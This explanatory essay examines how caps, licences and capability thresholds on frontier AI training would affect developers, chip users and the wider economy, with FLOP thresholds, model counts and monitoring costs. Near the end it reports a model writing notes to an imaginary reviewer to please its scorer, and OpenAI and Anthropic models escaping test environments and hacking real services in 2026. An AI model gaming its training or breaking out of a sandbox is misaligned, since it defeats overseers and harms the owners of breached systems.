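# How far limits on frontier AI training reach into the economy

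## What would a limit on frontier training restrict, and why is it called narrow?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have proposed limits on how developers create and release such models. Some proposals would ban the largest computations, others would require a licence for them, and others would halt a model that shows a dangerous ability. The aim is to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Supporters often call the limits narrow because they would apply to only a few companies and ordinary uses of AI would continue. But firms and governments hope that what those companies produce will bring growth, so limiting a handful of computations could affect many people outside those companies.

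### From training run to product

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the software turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer finds these numbers by working through examples and adjusting the numbers when the model makes mistakes. This computation is the training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish FLOP from FLOPS, which measures the speed of the hardware. A limit on training usually applies to total FLOP, so a developer cannot avoid it by using slower chips for longer.

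The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the resulting base model useful by training it further on chosen material, such as a collection of radiological images, or by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics and code. This stage needs less computing power but much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

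Customers buy a system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. A developer can sell access through such a product, or through a programming interface that other companies use to build their own products, such as customer-service chatbots. It can also keep a model for internal use, or release it as an open-weight model by publishing its parameters for anyone to download. Running a model on chips each time someone uses it is called inference. The developer invests in the training run first, and customers then pay for inference.

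Training, post-training and inference use the same kinds of chips but in very different concentrations. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model (though serving millions of customers at once takes many such clusters). A government can therefore ban large training runs without restricting inference, if it can tell which one a data centre is doing. Barnett notes that if rival states did not trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from inference.

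A limit on large training runs would also not stop all improvement in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers also use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads existing abilities cheaply, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

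### Caps, licences and capability thresholds

A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. A developer planning a larger run has to shrink it or drop it, and can't get an exemption by applying for one or passing a safety test. Drafts differ on how they treat existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of systems above the cap, so a finished model above it would have to leave the market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop new runs but keep current models in service. The two caps would therefore have very different costs on the day they took effect. Either would need regular revision, because better methods let developers reach a given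 capability with less computing power. Miotti expects the cap to fall over time and has the member states review it every year.

A training licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before starting a large run, by showing that it has met certain conditions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives examples of such conditions: security good enough to protect the model from theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before the run. The paper treats this separately from a licence to deploy, which is closer to how other high-risk industries work. The case for requiring a licence before training is that someone can steal or leak a model before its release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that a regulator could also require approval before a developer publishes a model's parameters or opens a programming interface. It draws comparisons with the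 US agencies that license aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants.

People who publicly support "licensing" do not always mean requiring permission to train. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Senate testimony from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who both supported licences and spoke of checks before deployment. The economic effect of a training licence depends mostly on how often the regulator refuses. The licence amounts to a cap if the regulator always refuses, but adds little more than paperwork and delay if it never does.

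A capability threshold restricts a model based on what it can do. The developer or an outside evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping with weapons or copying itself to other machines. If the model reaches the set level, the developer must add safeguards, restrict its release or halt development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, many of which would make permission to continue developing a model or release it depend on test results.

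Regulating the dangerous ability itself would be more direct, as Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Before a run starts, however, a developer can estimate how many FLOP it will use, and a regulator can check that number. The number is a crude measure of danger, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a limit on large runs "an imprecise approach to AI risk reduction", since much of the danger may arise in post-training or inference.

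Capability tests also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. Their own proposal uses both computing power and capability. Models above a computing threshold are audited, and the results inform a network of public institutes with authority to pause development. The timing of a restriction matters commercially to developers, because a computing cap forbids a training run before most of the money is spent, while a capability threshold can block a model whose training is already paid for.

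### Reporting, safeguards and bans

Many rules that mention frontier training do not ban anything. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and the runs went ahead. Miotti's treaty has a lower threshold above which developers must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The model still reaches customers, but at a higher cost. Belfield describes how a requirement to give notice of a planned run could grow into a requirement for a risk assessment, and then for approval in advance. Release could then require a separate approval.

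Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shown members of Congress a draft US bill on AI safety. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluators. The bill would also give the government a much narrower power to block a model's release or use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could do so only if a federal judge ordered it and there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

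A halt to deployment also affects customers sooner than a cap on future training. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export-control restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026, and that Anthropic restored it on July 1. A cap that covered only new training runs would have left both models on sale.

### The case for calling such limits narrow

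Supporters call a limit on frontier training narrow partly because it aims only to prevent catastrophe. *Frontier AI Regulation* reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other kinds of rule look inadequate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that each country has the right to choose how it uses AI, within very wide bounds set only by "truly catastrophic or existential harms." The paper prefers domestic governance to treaties, but a treaty's supporters can still use this principle to argue that a limit aimed only at catastrophe respects that right.

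Such a limit is also called narrow because it would bind few developers. Belfield observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. Developers below the threshold are exempt, and for those above it, compliance costs a small fraction of what they already spend on development.

The limits would not cover everyday AI. Under the regime Barnett describes, inference on existing systems remains legal because he does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues explicitly exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. Miotti's treaty leaves each state free to regulate AI below the treaty's thresholds as it sees fit.

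If all this holds, a state that signs gives up little freedom of action, which should make an agreement easier to sign and to keep. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a signatory is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly in a field where governments may quickly revise their view of risks and benefits. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* points out that international cooperation is itself costly and that not every AI issue needs it.

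The argument that the limit is narrow is strongest when it concerns the limit's purpose. The argument about who the limit covers holds for the direct ban but less well for its enforcement, because Barnett's regime would also move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Chip makers, cloud companies and researchers would therefore come under it too. Belfield's point about cost applies to notices, assessments and audits, but not to a training run that the regulator forbids, because the developer then loses the model and everything it might have earned.

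### Purpose, coverage and economic effect

A limit on frontier training can be called "narrow" in three separate senses. It has a narrow purpose if it targets one kind of harm. It has narrow coverage if it places duties or bans on few people and few activities. It has a small economic effect if the economy as a whole loses little, counting losses to people the rule never applies to.

Suppose a town has two hundred food businesses, one of which is its only flour mill. An inspector finds that dust in the mill could explode and orders it to stop. The order's only purpose is to prevent an explosion, and it covers one business in two hundred. Whether the town runs short of bread depends on how many bakeries buy from the mill, how much flour they have in store, and whether a mill in the next town can deliver, none of which appears in the order. By contrast, requiring all two hundred businesses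 to fill in a one-page form would have the widest possible coverage and cost almost nothing.

Unlike flour, a model is not used up, so a cap on new training runs would leave existing models in service and only stop developers from training better ones. The economic loss would therefore start near zero. It may grow each year, depending on how much businesses' future earnings relied on better models and how much they can still gain by making better use of the models they have.

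*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that a small number of firms in two states produce the most capable models. In most countries, therefore, a cap on frontier training might not restrict any domestic developer but still determine which models hospitals, banks and ministries can buy.

Not all supporters of strict limits claim that the economic effect would be small. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider it worth these losses. Barnett's phrase "relatively small costs today" refers to preparations that would let governments restrain AI later, not to the restraint itself. Even if a limit regulates few firms, the claim that it would cause little economic loss needs separate evidence.

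A limit on frontier training may be narrow in purpose and coverage but still have a large economic effect. Much of the evidence on this concerns training dependence, the share of AI's future economic value that requires new frontier training runs. If that share is low, the limit's economic effect could be small too. If it is high, a limit that binds only a handful of companies would hold back growth across the economy. Even pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, would then have a noticeable economic effect, and the question would be how much growth and freedom of action a state gives up by accepting the limit.

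## How many training runs and firms would be caught?

Belfield observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, but that implies narrow coverage only when the threshold is near the frontier. Laws and treaty drafts set thresholds from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A rule at the top of that range covers a handful of developers, while one at the bottom can cover a university laboratory.

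### Four thresholds and the models above them

The two lowest thresholds come from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and has placed duties on their providers since August 2025. California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires developers to ask permission before starting a run.

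Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many there will be by the end of 2028. The table combines these figures with Scher and colleagues' estimate for 10^24 FLOP. For the lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, it uses the number of models above 10^23 FLOP from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). This is a minimum because it leaves out models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

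| Threshold | Rule | What it triggers | Known models above it | Known developers above it | Forecast for end of 2028 (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | At least 324 (May 2025) | No figure | No figure |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on new runs | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) | At least 14 | No figure |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | 33 (mid-2025) | 12 | 165 (103 to 306) |
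| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Published safety information, incident reports | 3, one of them uncertain | 2 | 81 (45 to 148) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The other developers include the chip maker Nvidia, the telecoms group Huawei and the oil company Aramco, so even this threshold covers companies whose main business is not AI. Lowering it to 10^24 adds at least DeepSeek and Alibaba.

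A limit of 10^26 FLOP would catch only two companies. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6×10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3 and that Anthropic used 1.5×10^26 to train Claude Opus 4, but it calls the Claude estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5×10^25. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

The real numbers are almost certainly higher. The newest models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, and Epoch AI names 22 more that may exceed 10^25 FLOP. Many companies no longer disclose how much computing power they use, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's test scores. When it tested these estimates on models whose training compute it knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator with the power to demand the figures would not need to estimate them.

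### Training runs that never become a product

A count of released models leaves out much of the training that a limit would cover. Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shares an entry with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Developers also train many models only to compare methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who says companies need such experiments before they commit to a long and costly run.

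The MIRI draft also covers these experiments if they are large enough. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. There is no public data on how often experiments exceed 10^24 FLOP, but large developers have enough hardware to do it easily. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, at the end of 2025. At full rated speed, that many chips perform 10^24 operations in about ten minutes. OpenAI cannot devote all of its chips to one run, since many serve customers, but at that speed even 1% of them would reach 10^24 operations in under a day.

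For a large developer, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would stop far more than the one or two flagship runs a year that Belfield has in mind, because it would also forbid much of the testing that leads up to them.

### How fast the counts will grow

Any fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep buying more computing power. Epoch AI knows of only two models from 2020 that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. By May 2025 there were at least 324.

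To forecast the next few years, Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that developers spend 40% of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. By the end of 2028 they expect 81 above 10^26. On these forecasts, a regulator that raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2026 to reduce its workload would have about as many models to oversee two years later as it had before the change.

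Epoch AI bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning expect similar numbers, but both forecasts rely on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell inside their 90% range.

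Neither forecast is an estimate of how many models a particular law will cover. The EU does not regulate a model that a company offers only in China, and Kumar and Manning are unsure whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models extend to image and video generators. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may have its own duties, and the forecasts don't include those companies.

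The largest training runs may also grow more slowly than the forecasts assume. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run more than a year later. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that the big companies have put a lot of computing power into finding more efficient methods. If they continue, fewer models will cross 10^26 FLOP, but those below it will be more capable.

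### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, about 5×10^24. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which went on sale in March 2023, took about 20 times the limit and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using all four models, but no company could train a replacement with as much compute.

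Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

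The draft also prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because a ban on new models would achieve little if developers could keep improving old ones without limit. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. For GPT-4, the allowance is about half a percent of the original training compute. A company could still adapt an existing model to a new task, but not rebuild it through lengthy reinforcement learning.

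For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and give an international technical body access to its code and training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

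This lower threshold makes the coverage much broader. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. The draft's figure for the chip's speed gives 7.3 days if the chips run at their full rated speed throughout. Real training runs are less efficient, and at half speed the run would take about two weeks. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A doctoral student who wanted to train a medium-sized language model on such a cluster could therefore need the consent of two governments.

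The same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the draft lets clusters up to this size operate without inspection and requires monitoring for larger ones.

### Why a fixed cap has to tighten

As computing power grows, more models cross a fixed threshold, while algorithmic progress makes the models below it more capable. The first effect is the bigger problem for a law that only requires reports, because the regulator ends up reading files on models that are no longer remarkable and may want to raise the threshold. If a cap is meant to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of ability, the second effect is more serious, since a training run that was harmless when the cap took effect may, with the same number of FLOP, produce a dangerous model a few years later.

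The speed of this drift follows from a short calculation. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today and better methods divide the requirement by r each year. After t years it takes C / r^t. The requirement reaches a lower level T when

t = log(C / T) / log(r).

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, has been about 3. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after log(100) / log(3), or about 4.2 years. If progress were sixfold a year, the same drop would take about 2.6 years. By then, training a model with the capability now reached at the ban's limit would be an ordinary job for a university cluster.

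If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to lower the ban to about 3.3×10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two to keep the permitted capability constant. After 4.2 years, the ban would reach 10^22 FLOP, the current threshold for monitoring. The largest cluster exempt from inspection would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one after about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so home computers would become subject to inspection after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they would not want governments to try.

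With the ban fixed at 10^24 FLOP, a legal training run would match today's Grok 4 in less than six years if training efficiency tripled each year, and in three and a half years if it rose sixfold each year.

The threefold rate is an average, and a single invention can bring much faster progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A cap might also slow progress, because it would forbid large runs that developers use to test new methods. The historical rate was measured while those runs were legal, so it may be too high for a world with a ban. It is hard to say how much too high, since many methods can be tested on small models first.

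### Extending the limit to research

If better methods undermine a cap, a government can keep lowering the cap or slow the search for better methods. The MIRI draft tries to slow the search to reduce the need to lower the cap. Even partial success would help. If research restrictions cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would take more than 11 years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP.

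The draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on designing or manufacturing better AI chips and on spreading a training run over many sites, which would help a developer avoid inspection. The technical body would sort this research into a controlled class, which scientists may pursue under supervision, and a prohibited class, which states must prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The draft's exemption for specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, also covers research on them, as long as the work does not advance general abilities.

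Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but accept this one because they see no other way to keep a cap effective. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, and they hope for negligible damage outside AI. That hope is hard to reconcile with the ban on better chips. Nvidia, whose main business is AI chips, could keep selling its current designs under the draft but could not develop faster or more efficient ones. Companies that rent out computing power or build data centres would lose the yearly efficiency gains that lower their costs.

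Businesses would also have to plan around limits that could change at short notice. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

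Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run. At the start of each quarter, for example, a regulator could look up the largest existing model and apply its rules to every new one that uses at least a tenth as much compute. The median forecast for the number of models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% range runs from 6 to 35. Smaller developers and universities would stay outside the rule however much computing power they acquired, provided the leaders acquired more.

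Such a threshold suits a regulator with a fixed staff, and it preserves the claim that the rule affects only the leading companies. But because it rises with the largest run, it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. If Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is the largest run, the threshold is 5×10^25. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the threshold would pass 5×10^26 after about 17 months, and a developer could then repeat the Grok 4 run without falling under the rule. If algorithmic progress also cut the compute needed threefold a year, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold in about ten months. If that model could help someone build a biological weapon, a rival's larger model would not make it less dangerous. Kumar and Manning therefore base the choice of threshold on whether the risk comes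 from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance to the frontier.

A moving threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which companies now often keep secret. A developer could not tell years ahead whether its project would be covered, because that would depend on how large its competitors' runs were.

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run does not work for a ban. If governments forbade every run within a factor of ten of the largest, nobody could legally train a larger one, so the threshold would stay where it was on the first day. Algorithmic progress would then erode it like any other fixed cap.

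## Can AI use be spared when training is capped?

Supporters of a training cap expect everyone else to keep using existing models after developers stop making larger ones. That works only if today's services can keep running without further training, and if inspectors can check for forbidden training runs without disrupting permitted work.

### Where the computing power goes

An AI company uses computing power to serve customers (inference), run experiments and carry out the final training run, which produces the model it releases. The final run takes the smallest share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development (R&D) in 2024, with only 9.6% of that going to final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and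 unreleased models. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, so final runs made up about 7% of combined spending on R&D and inference.

Epoch AI estimates that inference had caught up with R&D by 2025, with each using roughly half of OpenAI's computing power. If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of the company's computing power. The split may have changed again in 2026, because OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

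Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many FLOP it took to train each company's released models, converted that into dollars using typical chip speeds and rental prices, and compared the result with the published spending. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Both figures have wide error bars, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

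These figures support the claim that a cap would not affect most computing power, at least if it stopped only final runs. Customers might even gain at first. If OpenAI could no longer train larger models, many of its experiments would lose their purpose, and it could use those chips to serve customers. Moving the whole R&D half to inference would roughly double its capacity to answer requests. But the figures show only how the chips are used, and even a small share can matter a great deal if the rest of the business depends on it.

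### Post-training a model that is already on sale

Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from post-training, so whether a cap covers it matters to customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final run than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and links this to the growing role of post-training. The MIRI draft would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5% of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.02% of what went into Grok 4. The models that took the most computing power to build, which are often the ones businesses most want, would therefore have the least room for improvement relative to their size.

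Post-training is also harder than pre-training to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it takes up much of the computation. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume that it runs chips further below their rated speed than pre-training does. An inspector watching a cluster used for reinforcement learning would see long stretches of what looks like ordinary use, interrupted by updates to the parameters.

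### More computation for each answer

A developer can also get better results from a finished model without changing it. The model can work through a problem in more steps before it answers, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best. Both methods use more inference but no training, so a cap on training does not restrict them.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in the computation used to run deployed models could undermine rules based on training compute. He distinguishes this from inference during training, where a model reasons at length and the developer then trains another model to reach the same results more directly. In that case, a regulator has to decide whether the computation that produced the training material counts towards the cap. If it doesn't, a developer could do most of the computation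 as inference and keep the training run below the limit.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* helps to show how a cap would affect the cost of using AI. It starts with older figures, when OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a year. Developers trained models on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing each one in training took about three times as much compute as in inference, so training a model took as much compute as some 30 trillion tokens of inference. Epoch AI's explanation for the similarity is that a developer who can trade training against inference while keeping performance the same should devote similar amounts of compute to each.

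A simple version of the trade-off shows why. Let t be the compute for training, i the compute for each answer and n the number of answers. The total is

t + n × i.

Suppose performance depends only on t × i, the training computation times the computation per answer, so a developer who halves training can make up for it by doubling the computation per answer. For a given performance and n answers, total computation is lowest when t = n × i, meaning training and answering use equal amounts. Call each amount 1, for a total of 2. If a cap cuts training to a tenth, the developer needs ten times as much computation per answer to reach the same performance. The total rises to 0.1 + 10, or about five times what it was.

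A cap on training could make it more expensive to get the level of AI that a larger model would have provided. The extra cost would depend on how many tasks a customer has. Suppose a task that would have cost $1 on the larger model costs $10 under the cap. A company with ten million such tasks a year would see its bill rise from $10 million to $100 million, and it might well settle for weaker AI. A criminal who needs help with one cyberattack would pay $10 instead of $1, which is hardly an obstacle.

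Real trade-offs are less simple, because extra attempts help most when a program can check which answer is right, and no amount of computation will make a weak model good at everything. But there will be plenty of chips for making those attempts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, each working as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own.

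Scher and colleagues think a cap on training would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but they accept that new ways of using inference could undermine it with little warning. Once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they say, governments must control its use as well as its training. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could speed up algorithmic progress. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive than their present proposal. The plan can therefore spare AI use only until such models exist, and the cap would have to come before them.

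### Keeping an old model useful

Under a long cap, businesses would rely on models that their developers could update only a little. Part of this problem is easy to solve with inference alone. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, but a product can search the web or read a company's files and give the model the new information with each request.

Some changes do require training, such as teaching a model a new programming language thoroughly. For a model of a given size, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would let a developer train DeepSeek-R1 on about 2.5% as much text as its original training used. That is enough for many corrections, but a developer that had to fit all its updates within a single limit of that size would eventually reach it.

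Repairing bad behaviour can also take training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, its model Mythos Preview began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during training. The model had learned to please whoever scored its work. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the habit and restarted from an earlier version. If such a fault were found after a model's release, the developer could add a filter around the model or train it further. Training for safety uses the same methods as training for ability, so the stricter the limit, the less room developers would have for either repairs or improvements.

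Nobody knows how quickly a general-purpose model loses its value when its developer can't replace it. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and the companies that make such products have released new models ever since.

### What monitoring asks of permitted users

Counting operations is not enough to enforce a cap on training, because inference uses operations too. At their full rated speed, a thousand H100 chips perform 10^24 operations in under twelve days, whether they are training a model or answering customers. A meter that switched the chips off at that point would shut down lawful services too. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are doing, so they have to deal with people who have no interest in training a frontier model.

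Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would first find the chips by tracing sales records, requiring owners to report, monitoring electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and carrying out short-notice inspections. Each country would then gather its chips into a limited number of declared data centres, where inspectors would have continuous physical access to them, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can show whether a chip is training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues expect such devices to allow more kinds of use with fewer visits.

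Outside these data centres, the draft's limit of 16 H100s applies. Nvidia usually sells them in servers of eight, so an owner could keep two servers in one place. Newer chips are faster, so the limit allows fewer of them. A bank that runs a fraud detector on its own machines, or a hospital that keeps patient records off the internet, could easily exceed the limit. Either would have to move the work into a monitored data centre, accept inspectors on its premises or use fewer chips, even though its activity is legal.

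There may be many of these users, since Epoch AI finds that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so inspectors looking for OpenAI's training runs would mostly visit buildings that belong to other companies and may hold other customers' data. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

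The draft exempts specific applications such as self-driving cars, but this offers only partial relief because it also limits the number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their use. A carmaker with a large cluster would still have to keep it in a monitored facility, since inspectors couldn't otherwise tell whether it was training a driving system or a general-purpose model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose other controls, which would reach chip buyers directly. Sellers would check their customers' identity, a global registry would record who holds which chips, and checks after the sale would confirm where the chips are. Hardware could also cap computation or limit how many chips work together. Al Ramiah and colleagues say some of these mechanisms aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. They also suggest quotas on chip production. A quota would affect every user,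 because fewer chips would mean less inference capacity and probably higher prices.

The burden would be slight for a company that buys AI through a website or a programming interface. It owns no chips, and its supplier would deal with the inspectors and pass on the cost. The size of that cost is uncertain, but OpenAI's safety monitoring gives a rough idea of what closer supervision would involve. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that checking its models for unauthorised actions during training and testing adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Distinguishing training from inference should cost much less than checking what a model does. If governments extended their controls to inference, the cost could come closer to OpenAI's figure.

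### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems during tests. The table lists the main pauses in training. In the table, "environment" means a set of practice tasks, with a way of scoring them, that a developer uses for reinforcement learning.

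| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its environments for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until August 28 |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
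| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days |

The summer pauses hardly affected customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and its work on customer-facing products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the first customers on September 3, six days after the large run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had built the model with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips. The release did not depend on the paused work, because the larger runs that OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra.

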